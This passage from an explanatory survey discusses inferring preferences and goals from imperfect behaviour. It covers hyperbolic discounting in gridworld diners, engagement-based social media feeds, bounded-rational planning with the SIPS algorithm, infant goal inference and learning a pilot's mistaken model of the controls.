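where k sets how impatient he is. Suppose k is 1 and the delay is in days. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, he values the larger sum at 110/2 = $55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, he values them at 100/31 = $3.23 and 110/32 = $3.44, so he prefers to wait. But when the thirtieth day comes he faces the first choice again, and he takes the $100. His preference changes once the smaller sum is less than nine days away. A k of 1 is very steep, but any k above 0.1 produces a reversal with these sums.

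The constant discount factor in the shopper's example reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of waiting, so it cannot produce a preference reversal. A person who discounts this way and prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow also prefers $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31.

The same arithmetic explains how Alice and Beth behave. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to each of them, a meal at the cafe is worth 10, and k is 1 per step.

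| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut branch | 4 | 1.20 |
| Doughnut branch on the way to the cafe | 5 | 1.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 6 | 1.43 |
| Cafe by the long route | 7 | 1.25 |

Alice picks the short route to the cafe because it has the highest value, 1.43. Five steps later she reaches the doughnut shop. The doughnut is now worth the full 6, while the cafe, one step further on, is worth 10/2 = 5, so she goes into the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues call her a *naive* planner because she assumes that she will weigh things later as she does now.

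Beth has the same tastes and impatience, but she is a *sophisticated* planner, who predicts her own future choices correctly. She knows that the short route would end in a doughnut, so she values it at only 1.00 and takes the long route. If the long route were one step longer, its value would drop to 1.11 and she would go straight to the nearer doughnut branch. If the cafe were worth more than 12 to her, she could walk past the doughnut shop without going in, and she would predict this correctly.

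In the full model, the expected value of action a in state s, at a delay of d steps from the present, is

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a) / (1 + k·d) + E[EU(s′,a′,d+1)]

where U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the planner expects to take there. The two types of planner differ only in how they predict a′. The naive planner predicts it with the discount for delay d + 1, and the sophisticated planner predicts it with a delay of 0, which is what the delay will be when the moment arrives. Both then act according to the Boltzmann formula, so they also make random slips.

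### Inferring the taste and the weakness together

The observer sees only the diner's walk. Evans and colleagues let her infer five things from it at once: the diner's rewards, his beliefs about which places are open, his type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), his k and his rationality parameter β. She starts by treating all values within certain limits as equally probable, then updates the probability of each combination as in Bayesian IRL. The town is small enough for a computer to go through a whole grid of combinations.

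Alice's walk then means either that she acts almost at random or that she is naive and likes the cafe better than doughnuts, but not much better. With the numbers above and no random slips, a naive Alice sets out for the cafe only if it is worth more than 8.4 to her, and gives in only if it is worth less than 12. Beth takes her detour only if the cafe is worth between 9.6 and 12 to her. So a walk that ends in a doughnut can be evidence of a preference for the cafe.

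The difference matters most when the observer watches for several days. Suppose a diner eats doughnuts on two days out of three. An observer with a plain Boltzmann model, β = 1 and two hypotheses (either doughnuts are better by 1 or the cafe is) becomes 73% sure that he prefers doughnuts. More days in the same proportion make her surer, as with the shopper's wet evenings.

Evans and colleagues applied their model to three such days. On one, the diner takes Beth's detour to the cafe. On the other two he eats doughnuts, but one map has a closed road and the other has a third doughnut branch. In the worked example, Beth goes to the nearer doughnut branch if the long route is closed or if a new branch opens next to the cafe on that route. She can therefore eat doughnuts on two days out of three while valuing the cafe at 10 and doughnuts at 6. The joint inference gave a probability of 0.59 that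 the diner prefers the cafe. A model without hyperbolic discounting gave a higher probability to a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as a random slip.

A probability of 0.59 favours this explanation only weakly, and the explanation may be wrong. The probability rises if the observer initially considers very erratic diners less likely, because erratic behaviour is the main rival explanation.

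The diner may also be misinformed. Beth's long route goes past the noodle shop. Suppose that the shop is closed and the observer does not know whether Beth has heard. Perhaps Beth was avoiding doughnuts, but perhaps she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. If she was confident that it was open, her route is best explained by a strong liking for noodles. If she knew that it was closed, the route reveals nothing about how much she likes them. The observer therefore has to keep both possibilities, each with its own conclusion about noodles. (Beth is wrong here about the state of the town. The pilot's case concerns people who are wrong about what their actions do.)

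### What people made of the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of people who looked at the same maps, because they had no real diners whose preferences they could check.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the diner was well informed, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four ready-made explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. Explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks scored lower. People find temptation a natural explanation, but they already knew from the earlier walks which meal the diner preferred.

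In the second experiment, the participants didn't have that help. They saw one walk, knew nothing about the diner's tastes or knowledge, and wrote their own explanations (31 people for Alice, 40 for Beth). Most didn't mention temptation. They more often supposed that the diner was misinformed or liked one place better. One wrote of Alice's walk that "He did not know there was a closer location". The model also ranked temptation below these explanations, because temptation fits the walk only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, such as the 8.4 to 12 of the worked example. For both walks, the model and the participants agreed on which of four types of explanation was the worst.

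In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three days with two doughnut meals and judged which place the diner preferred. The cafe was chosen by 54%, which Evans and colleagues present as a majority that matches the model's 59%. But the split was only 27 to 23, and if everyone had tossed a coin, a result at least this favourable to the cafe would occur about one time in three. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but that is one standard error for a sample of this size, and the 95% margin is about 14 points. The result is therefore statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It does show that people don't simply count meals, because if they did, nearly everyone would have chosen doughnuts.

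The method has three further limits. Evans and colleagues chose which biases to model, so the method would classify a diner who ate doughnuts out of habit as tempted, misinformed or erratic. (The experiments with gridworld demonstrators, described later, are an attempt to learn biases without naming them first.) The method checks every combination of rewards, beliefs and biases, which is feasible in a tiny town but would take far too long in a realistic setting. Finally, the experiments use human judgement as the standard of correctness, but people may misread each other in the same way as the model does. Evans and colleagues name realistic settings and a better standard as the priorities for further work.

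### Feeds that treat attention as preference

Social media companies make the doughnut inference on a much larger scale. They record what each user clicks, shares and lingers over, and show them more of the same. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Companies also demote things like clickbait and fake accounts, so they don't rely on engagement alone.

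Attention is ambiguous evidence. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds, and gives six possible explanations, all of which leave the company with the same record. The user may like such videos. He may also think them a waste of time, he may watch because he hates them, or he may have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him.

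Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. If the host refills it, the guest may be delighted, or he may eat a second bowl that he didn't want. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it.

In the model, two systems share control of the user. System 2 is patient and looks ahead. It gets an average value v from each item as long as its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of what he could be doing instead. System 1 is impulsive. An item appeals to it with probability p, and the user then goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the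 content.

A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1−q) items on average. In the second, system 1 keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1−p) items, which cost him time and give him nothing. In total:

items per visit = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net value = (v − W)/(1−q) − W·p/(1−p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, much as Beth stays away from the doughnut shop. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give:

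| The feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds his interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as he will tolerate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Still more moreish | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

If visits grow from two items to five, the company cannot tell from their length whether the user now gets a benefit of 10 from each visit or only 1. If it keeps making the feed more moreish because visits keep getting longer, the user eventually gains nothing, and one step later he quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so the trouble comes from reading behaviour as preference rather than from greed.

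Even without temptation, a longer visit can be worse for the user. Someone who needs one short instructional video may sit through a long series because the feed offers that instead.

More data of the same kind would not help, but other kinds of data might. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are after long and short visits, and measuring how many people come back as well as how long they stay. A company could also suggest that users take a break. If many then leave, impulse was probably keeping them there.

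Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose to combine clicks with ratings. They assume that each item has an enrichment u, its lasting value to the user, and a temptation v, its immediate appeal. Clicks and ratings both depend on a weighted average of the two, but people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose. Suppose that it makes up a quarter of the score behind a choice and three quarters of a rating. Then

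u = (3 × rating − choice score) / 2

and the company can recover the enrichment from the two records. In practice it must estimate the weights as well.

Recommending the most enriching item is still not enough, because the user may not choose it. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their method therefore considers how likely the user is to choose the item over the alternatives. It gave users more enrichment than the methods it was compared with, both in a simulation and in a test with real film ratings. But the clicks in the second test were simulated, and both tests assumed that users choose the way the theory says they do.

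### How large the gap is

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. They collected the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users first, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological tweets, but its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

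Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on the same platform under its new name. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction.

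In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on three platforms for up to six months. The new rankings favoured constructive posts, reliable news or content that appealed to both political parties. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. A company that equated time with preference would conclude that people liked the changes on X and disliked them on Facebook. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, but that figure combines all three platforms, so we can't tell from it whether people on X spent longer on a feed they liked less.

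In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. When the participants put together a feed for an imaginary user, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. The researchers had excluded people without a gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

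Asking people what they want helps somewhat. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. A structured manual procedure barely beat the baseline, at 33% against 28%, so it matters how one asks. People's answers are also incomplete. An audit of news recommenders, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), found that stated wishes capture a reader's general interests better than the range of what he reads or how his reading varies with the situation.

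### Which of two preferences counts

Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards as the diner's preferences and the discounting as a bias. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they take system 2's preferences to be the "actual" ones. Neither decision follows from the data. Alice does prefer the doughnut when she is at the door of the doughnut shop, so an observer who sides with the preference she had five steps earlier is making a value judgement, and someone could reasonably make the opposite one. Plans can be too strict, and a person who regrets every doughnut might benefit more from regretting them less than from eating fewer.

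Brown's answer draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. An addict who hates his addiction wants the drug but does not want to want it. On this view the observer doesn't have to choose between the two preferences, because the person has already endorsed one of them. The endorsed preference is not always the patient one. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She has followed a long-term plan for years without endorsing it, so an observer who always sided with the patient preference would keep her in the law firm.

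It can also be hard to find out what someone endorses. Psychologists have found that people form some preferences only when asked about them, so a survey may create part of what it measures. Brown accepts this but replies that people still need to know themselves well to form preferences that will suit them.

People's behaviour helps somewhat in answering this objection, since they sometimes inconvenience themselves to resist temptation, as Beth does by walking an extra step. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), which Brown cites, participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less and that the wish lasts. It doesn't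 fully answer the objection, because people tend to set limits when the temptation is some way off, and Beth too would choose differently at the door.

The most convincing reply is that nobody can avoid the value judgement. A company that treats clicks as preferences sides with the user's impulses without asking the user. An observer can at least separate inferring what Alice values from deciding whether to help her. If the observer infers that Alice values the cafe at 10 and doughnuts at 6, and that her k is 1, he can report these numbers and use them to predict what Alice will want at every point of the walk. He can then ask Alice, preferably before she reaches the doughnut shop, whether she wants help getting past it. Brown similarly argues for feeds that users can control and that explain their recommendations.

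What people want on reflection is not always good for others. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said he wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards his own side. The share of tweets attacking his opponents stayed about the same.

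## The puzzle solver whose plan fails

Alice's preferences changed on the way to the cafe, but someone can also want the same thing throughout and fail to get it because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) studies this with a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent walks through a maze towards one of three coloured gems, which may lie behind locked doors. Each key works only once. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem and should collect two other keys before opening any doors, but it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem and can then never reach it.

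### Why the Boltzmann model misses the goal

A smaller puzzle shows the difficulty. A man stands in a hall holding one key, with a locked door on either side. The left door leads to a cupboard with two more keys. The right door leads to a short passage that ends at another locked door, with a red gem just behind it. A yellow gem lies in the open, five steps up the hall. He gains 10 for getting the gem he wants, loses 1 for each move, and can give up at any time. To get the red gem, he must first fetch the keys from the cupboard, and the whole route takes seven moves. If he opens the right door first, he uses up his only key and can't open the door at the end of the passage.

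| His next move | Value if he wants red | Value if he wants yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 3 | 4 |
| Open the right door | −1 | 4 |
| Walk on up the hall | 1 | 5 |

He opens the right door. A perfect solver would not do this whichever gem he wanted, so an observer who assumes perfection cannot explain it. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a man who wants the red gem opens the right door 1.6% of the time. One who wants the yellow gem does so 21% of the time, because for him it only wastes a move. An observer who uses this model and initially thought both gems equally likely is now 93% sure that he wants the yellow one, although he has just opened the door to the red one.

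As with the beginner's free pawn, β changes only the strength of this evidence. At β = 0.1 the observer still leans slightly towards yellow (54%). She learns little about the red gem directly from his later moves, because none of them can bring him closer to it, and in the model they are all equally pointless for a man who wants it. She can only notice that he is not heading for the yellow gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues saw standard methods fail in similar ways. When the agent spent its key on the way to the blue gem, Bayesian IRL gave the red gem the highest probability both before and after the failure. They also tested a plan recognition method, which assigns a lower probability to a goal the more the agent's route exceeds the shortest route to it. This method assumes that the agent can always reach every goal. After the failure, it returned to equal probabilities for all three gems, although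 it had already ruled out the red one.

### A planner that stops early

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the imperfection in the agent's planning instead of its actions. Their agent examines a limited number of states, carries out the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer does not know the limit, so she treats it as random, as the latent inference budget model does in the chess case. With the settings used in most tests, the agent examines 38 states on average.

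A rule of thumb guides the search. Each state s gets an estimated total cost

f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

where c is the number of moves needed to get there and h is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. The agent chooses which state to examine next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where γ sets how random the search is. At γ = 0.1, a state that looks one move worse is about 22,000 times less likely to be next. At γ = 0.5, it is only about 7 times less likely.

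The plan fails because the man's rule of thumb, h, ignores locked doors. It puts the end of the passage one step from the red gem and the cupboard three steps away. A short search therefore ends in the passage, and the man opens the right-hand door. A longer search reaches the locked door, for which he has no key, and goes on to find the cupboard. With the same goal and the same rule of thumb, he can succeed or fail depending on how long he thinks.

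### Following several plans at once

The observer now has to consider every goal together with every partial plan the agent might have made, which is far too many combinations to list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), handles this with a particle filter, which follows a limited number of hypotheses, called particles, and adjusts their weights with each observation. Each particle consists of a goal and the plan the agent has made for it so far.

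Suppose the man starts one step short of the two doors. The observer creates 100 particles, 50 for each gem, and runs the planner once for each. Of the red particles, say 30 get a short search and plan to open the right door, while 20 get a long search and plan to open the left one. The yellow particles plan to walk straight up the hall. After each move she compares what she sees with what each particle predicted. Because she might have misperceived something, she does not delete a particle that was wrong but multiplies its weight by 0.05. (This is a simplification: SIPS scores errors about positions and errors about doors separately.)

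| What the man does | Red, short search | Red, long search | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Steps forward | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Opens the right door | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Walks up to the second door | 99.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

When he opens the right door, the observer is now 93% sure that he wants the red gem, whereas under the Boltzmann model she was 93% sure that he wanted the yellow one. She doesn't change her mind when he runs out of keys, because the leading particles had predicted that he would.

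The method also saves computation, because the observer extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end. Standard Bayesian IRL has to solve the whole puzzle for every goal before the first move.

After a while most particles have almost no weight. SIPS then *resamples*: it copies the heavy particles and drops most of the light ones. This can eliminate the true goal if it looked improbable early on. An optional step called *rejuvenation* can bring the true goal back by proposing goals close to the agent's current position. Rejuvenation can also propose a new plan from the moment when a particle's predicted path left the agent's real path.

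### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four kinds of task: the gem puzzle, a taxi that carries a passenger, an attacker with 20 possible goals on a computer network, and Block Words, where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. They compared it mainly with Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann agents. That method could not handle the larger tasks, so they added an "oracle" version that was given in advance the states the agents would visit. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and the average computing time per step.

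| Task | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Block Words | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Network attack | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In the gem puzzle and the network attack, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance because its calculations never finished properly. This is good evidence that SIPS is practical where ordinary Bayesian IRL is not, but it doesn't show much about which model of mistakes is better. The oracle version allows a fairer comparison of the models, and it ranked the true goal first slightly more often than SIPS did. But SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher probability, such as 0.61 in the gem puzzle, against 0.42 for the oracle version. Plan recognition was generally the most accurate method, but it needed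 up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS.

These figures provide little evidence about how SIPS handles failed plans. Most of the tasks do not allow irreversible failure, and the researchers ran these tests without rejuvenation, which SIPS needs for badly failed plans. The agents that made mistakes also planned exactly as SIPS assumes. In a separate test with 30 attempts by each of five volunteers, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in Block Words. So the method does not depend on an exact model of how the person plans.

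The better evidence on failure is a comparison with human observers, who watched ten attempts at the gem puzzle, six of them failed or clearly suboptimal. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of oracle Bayesian IRL. In one attempt the agent passed a key it needed and later turned back for it. The judgements of both people and SIPS about its goal shifted as soon as it turned round, while Bayesian IRL still favoured the wrong gem. In the Boltzmann model an agent quite often undoes its own moves by accident, so turning back is weak evidence of its goal, whereas in SIPS it indicates a new plan. This was only a pilot study, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

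### Mistakes in goals, plans and actions

A short-sighted plan is not the only way to fail. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the SIPS model to cover three kinds of mistake:

- In a *goal mistake*, the agent temporarily pursues something similar to what it wants, such as the spelling "paer" instead of "pear".
- In a *plan mistake*, it does not look far enough ahead, and spends its only key or buries a block that it will need later.
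- In an *action mistake*, it plans correctly but does something else, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

At each step, the agent has a small chance of swapping its goal for a scrambled version or returning to the original. It also has a separate small chance of carrying out a random action instead of the planned one. The observer infers the original goal, along with the mistakes that best explain the behaviour.

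The same behaviour often has several possible explanations. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys, that looks like a slip. Alanqary and colleagues point out that a bad plan is more likely if she walks all the way to the bus stop first.

They tested the model on 16 attempts at the gem puzzle, designed to contain particular mistakes. Participants watched animations, said at several points which gem the agent wanted, and earned more money for correct answers. In one animation, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors before the red gem and gets stuck at the second. The 18 participants whose answers counted recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew that the agent would never reach it. The model inferred the same goal at that point. A Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem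 and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem that the agent could still reach without a key. The same reversal occurred in the example of the man in the hall.

Over all 16 attempts, the model's judgements correlated with the participants' at 0.87, higher than for any of the alternatives. When Alanqary and colleagues removed only plan mistakes from the model, it did much worse on failed plans, and when they removed only action mistakes, it did much worse on slips. But when the agent had made only slips, the simpler models that allow only slips did slightly better than the full model.

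In Block Words, with 27 participants, the correlation was 0.86. When the agent stacked "paer", people saw a misspelling of "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap" as more likely because the agent could reach them from there in fewer moves. But the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent only had to undo one or two moves, which looks like a slip. A model of planning therefore seems to matter most when a mistake takes many moves or can't be undone.

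Alanqary and colleagues tuned each model's settings to the same human judgements they then used to compare the models. They checked that the full model's advantage did not depend on a few lucky settings, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation for it. Their study also has an advantage over the one with Alice and Beth, because they designed the attempts and so knew the agent's true goal.

People can infer what someone is trying to do even when they don't identify that person's mistake. When the researchers asked participants about mistakes after the last two animations, 81% noticed them in the gem puzzle and 70% in Block Words. But participants correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time.

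### What infants make of a failed attempt

People learn very early to see goals in failed attempts. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed five unfamiliar toys to 40 children aged 18 months, in four groups of ten. One group watched an adult try to use each toy and fail three times in different ways. His hands slipped off a dumbbell he was trying to pull apart, or he aimed a stick at a button and missed. He made no comment and did not look disappointed. A second group saw him succeed.

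Children who had seen only failures then carried out 4.0 of the five intended acts on average, and those who had seen successes carried out 3.8. The two groups were about equally quick, so the first group was not using trial and error. Two control groups averaged only 1.2 and 1.0. One had seen no demonstration, and the other had watched the adult handle the toys without trying to do anything in particular. Nine of the ten children in that last group copied some of his arbitrary movements. Children of this age can therefore copy what they see, but after a failed attempt they did what the adult had been trying to do.

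In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a mechanical device with pincers pull on the dumbbell and slip off without separating it. Sixty percent of the children who watched the person then pulled the toy apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. The movements alone were evidently not enough to suggest the goal. Meltzoff cautioned that the children may have understood that people's actions have goals without thinking of intentions in anyone's mind.

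The study is strong evidence that people infer goals from failure without needing to see a success. It supports only part of the SIPS model, though, because the adult's failures looked like slips. They did not show that infants understand short-sighted plans. (The children also had to work out that the adult had failed. Learning from demonstrations that come labelled as failures is an easier problem, which the Atari case takes up.)

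### Goals that nobody listed in advance

SIPS needs a list of possible goals. If the man in the hall only wants to see what is behind the right door, the observer will still conclude that he wants one of the gems. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, relaxed this requirement in Block Words by allowing any English word the available blocks could spell, which gave between 145 and 807 possible goals.

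The algorithm guesses new goals from what the agent has already built, then checks whether the agent's actions fit those goals. When the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", the algorithm may guess "pink". If the agent then puts "t" on the "p" block, the "ink" stack still suggests "pink", but someone spelling "pink" would not cover the "p", so the guess loses most of its weight.

In an experiment with 100 people, the algorithm came closest to human guesses when it followed only two hypotheses at a time. On a scale where identical sets of guesses score 1, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for a method that considered every word. People scored 0.44 when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared them with each other. The algorithm's advantage over the exhaustive method is small, but it used a fraction of the computation. It still needs a source of plausible guesses, and here it used a table of word frequencies.

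A language model can supply the guesses for everyday goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot assistant for cooking. A person says something like "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts to boil water. The language model proposes dishes that would fit, scores them, and revises the list as the person continues. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum possible for the dishes on its list, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. That penalty is highest just after a question and then falls. The system made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only actions or only language. Asking would also help in the gem puzzle, if the observer asks before the man uses his key.

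SIPS also needs a correct model of the puzzle: where the doors are, what the keys do, and which actions are possible. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) calls the dependence on hand-written goals and rules a general limitation of Bayesian methods. Language models can also write some of this. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used a language model to translate verbal descriptions of a similar puzzle into code, and then inferred the goal by Bayesian methods. The results correlated with human judgements at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 did especially badly when a key opened only doors of a different colour. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, added pictures and found that their system matched people better than OpenAI's o3 did. Language models have improved a great deal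 since, so these gaps may have closed.

Both systems are better than SIPS at setting up the puzzle but worse at allowing for failure, because they went back to modeling people as Boltzmann agents. The 2023 version scores each action by the best possible plan that could follow it, so a man who wastes his only key should mislead it just as he misled the observer in the hall.

Two papers from 2026 try to avoid calculating perfect plans. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a language model predicts what a person would do for each candidate goal, and the robot compares these predictions with what the person does. *GRAIL* instead learns from suboptimal demonstrations, so its predictions include habitual detours. In one test with four goals, it identified the right one every time from the first 30% of the agent's path. Both methods still choose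 from a list of candidate goals, and GRAIL can learn only the mistakes in its demonstrations.

Even a correct model of the puzzle may differ from the solver's own. Alanqary and colleagues assume that the agent and the observer share the same model. But suppose the man in the hall believes that a key can open any number of doors. Given that belief, opening the right door first is the best plan for reaching the red gem. SIPS would still infer the correct goal, but it would attribute his failure to too little thought, when he needed someone to tell him how the keys work.

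## The pilot who misunderstands the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study mistakes like the man's false belief about keys, in which someone plans sensibly but is wrong about how the world works. Their main example is Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to try to land a falling spacecraft between two flags. New players often crash. They seem to underestimate gravity, so they slow the fall too little or too late.

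An observer who knows the game's physics and assumes the player does too will mistake late braking for a wish to crash, because a player who knew how fast the lander falls and wanted to land safely would have braked earlier. The Boltzmann model does not correct this error, because the player makes the same mistake in every game and each crash adds to the evidence for a wish to crash.

People often misjudge physics. Reddy and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which people predicting the paths of moving objects tended to ignore or underestimate inertia.

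### One button, two goals

Suppose the lander hovers halfway between two landing pads, and the pilot has two buttons. The left button fires the thruster on the left side, which pushes the lander to the right. A beginner may well expect it to move the lander left. Landing on the pad he wants is worth 2 to him, and the other is worth 0. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, he has an 88% chance of pressing the button that he thinks leads to his pad.

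| What the pilot believes | Presses left if he wants the left pad | Presses left if he wants the right pad |
|---|---|---|
| The left button moves the lander left (wrong) | 88% | 12% |
| The left button moves the lander right (correct) | 12% | 88% |

When he presses the left button, an observer who assumes he understands the controls becomes 88% sure that he wants the right pad. After three presses she is 99.8% sure. But if he has the buttons reversed, the same presses are equally good evidence that he wants the left pad. An observer who starts out thinking both pads and both beliefs about the controls equally likely learns nothing about his goal, even from a hundred presses. She learns only that he either wants the right pad and understands the controls, or wants the left pad and has the buttons reversed.

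She can break the tie with a task whose goal she knows. She asks him to land on the right pad, and he presses the right button. He is 7.4 times as likely to do this if he has the buttons reversed, so she is now 88% sure that he has. When he next chooses a pad for himself and presses the left button, she can be 79% sure that he wants the left one. After three practice tasks with the same result, the figure would be 88%, which is all that a single press can tell her at β = 1. (This assumes that he does not learn from seeing the lander go the wrong way.)

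### Fitting the pilot's own physics

The method of Reddy and colleagues does the same for more complicated controls. The observer first watches the pilot on tasks with known goals and estimates his *internal dynamics* T(s′|s,a), the probability he assigns to ending up in state s′ if he takes action a in state s. She has to work out which physics would make his actions sensible, because the lander's recorded movements show what really happened and not what he expected.

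The method assumes that he follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so that the probability of an action in task i is proportional to exp(Qᵢ(s,a)). The Q-values have to satisfy a constraint, the *soft Bellman equation*:

Qᵢ(s,a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · [Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γ · Vᵢ(s′)]

Vᵢ(s) = log Σₐ exp(Qᵢ(s,a))

Here Rᵢ is the known reward function for the task, γ is the discount factor, and Vᵢ(s) is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value in state s. The first line sets an action's Q-value to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the pilot expects, so it links his actions to his beliefs. In the example with the two pads, a pilot who wants the left pad gives the left button a Q of 2 if he has the buttons reversed, and a Q of 0 if he understands them.

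Each task has its own Q-values, but all tasks share one T. A program searches for the T and the Q-values that make the recorded actions most probable, with a penalty for violating the constraint. In large problems, it checks the constraint on a random sample of states because it cannot check them all.

With only one task, a T in which the pilot expects every action to take him straight to the target could explain everything he does. Using several tasks rules this out, because the same T must explain flights to different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting T to results that some real action could produce. T can then represent a pilot who confuses one button with another, but not one who expects to jump across the screen.

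The observer can use the fitted T to infer unknown goals, by running an ordinary IRL method with T in place of the real physics. She can also use it to correct the controls without knowing the goal. Whenever the pilot presses a button, a program uses T to work out where he expects to go next, then takes the action whose real result is closest to that. If the pilot with the reversed buttons presses left, the program fires the right thruster, and the lander moves left as he intended.

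### Simulated pilots and real ones

The first tests used a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. The simulated user had four direction buttons but was wrong about which did what. The program was given 1,000 demonstrations for each practice task, and its estimate of the user's beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. It did better when the user's misconception was the same everywhere than when it varied from place to place.

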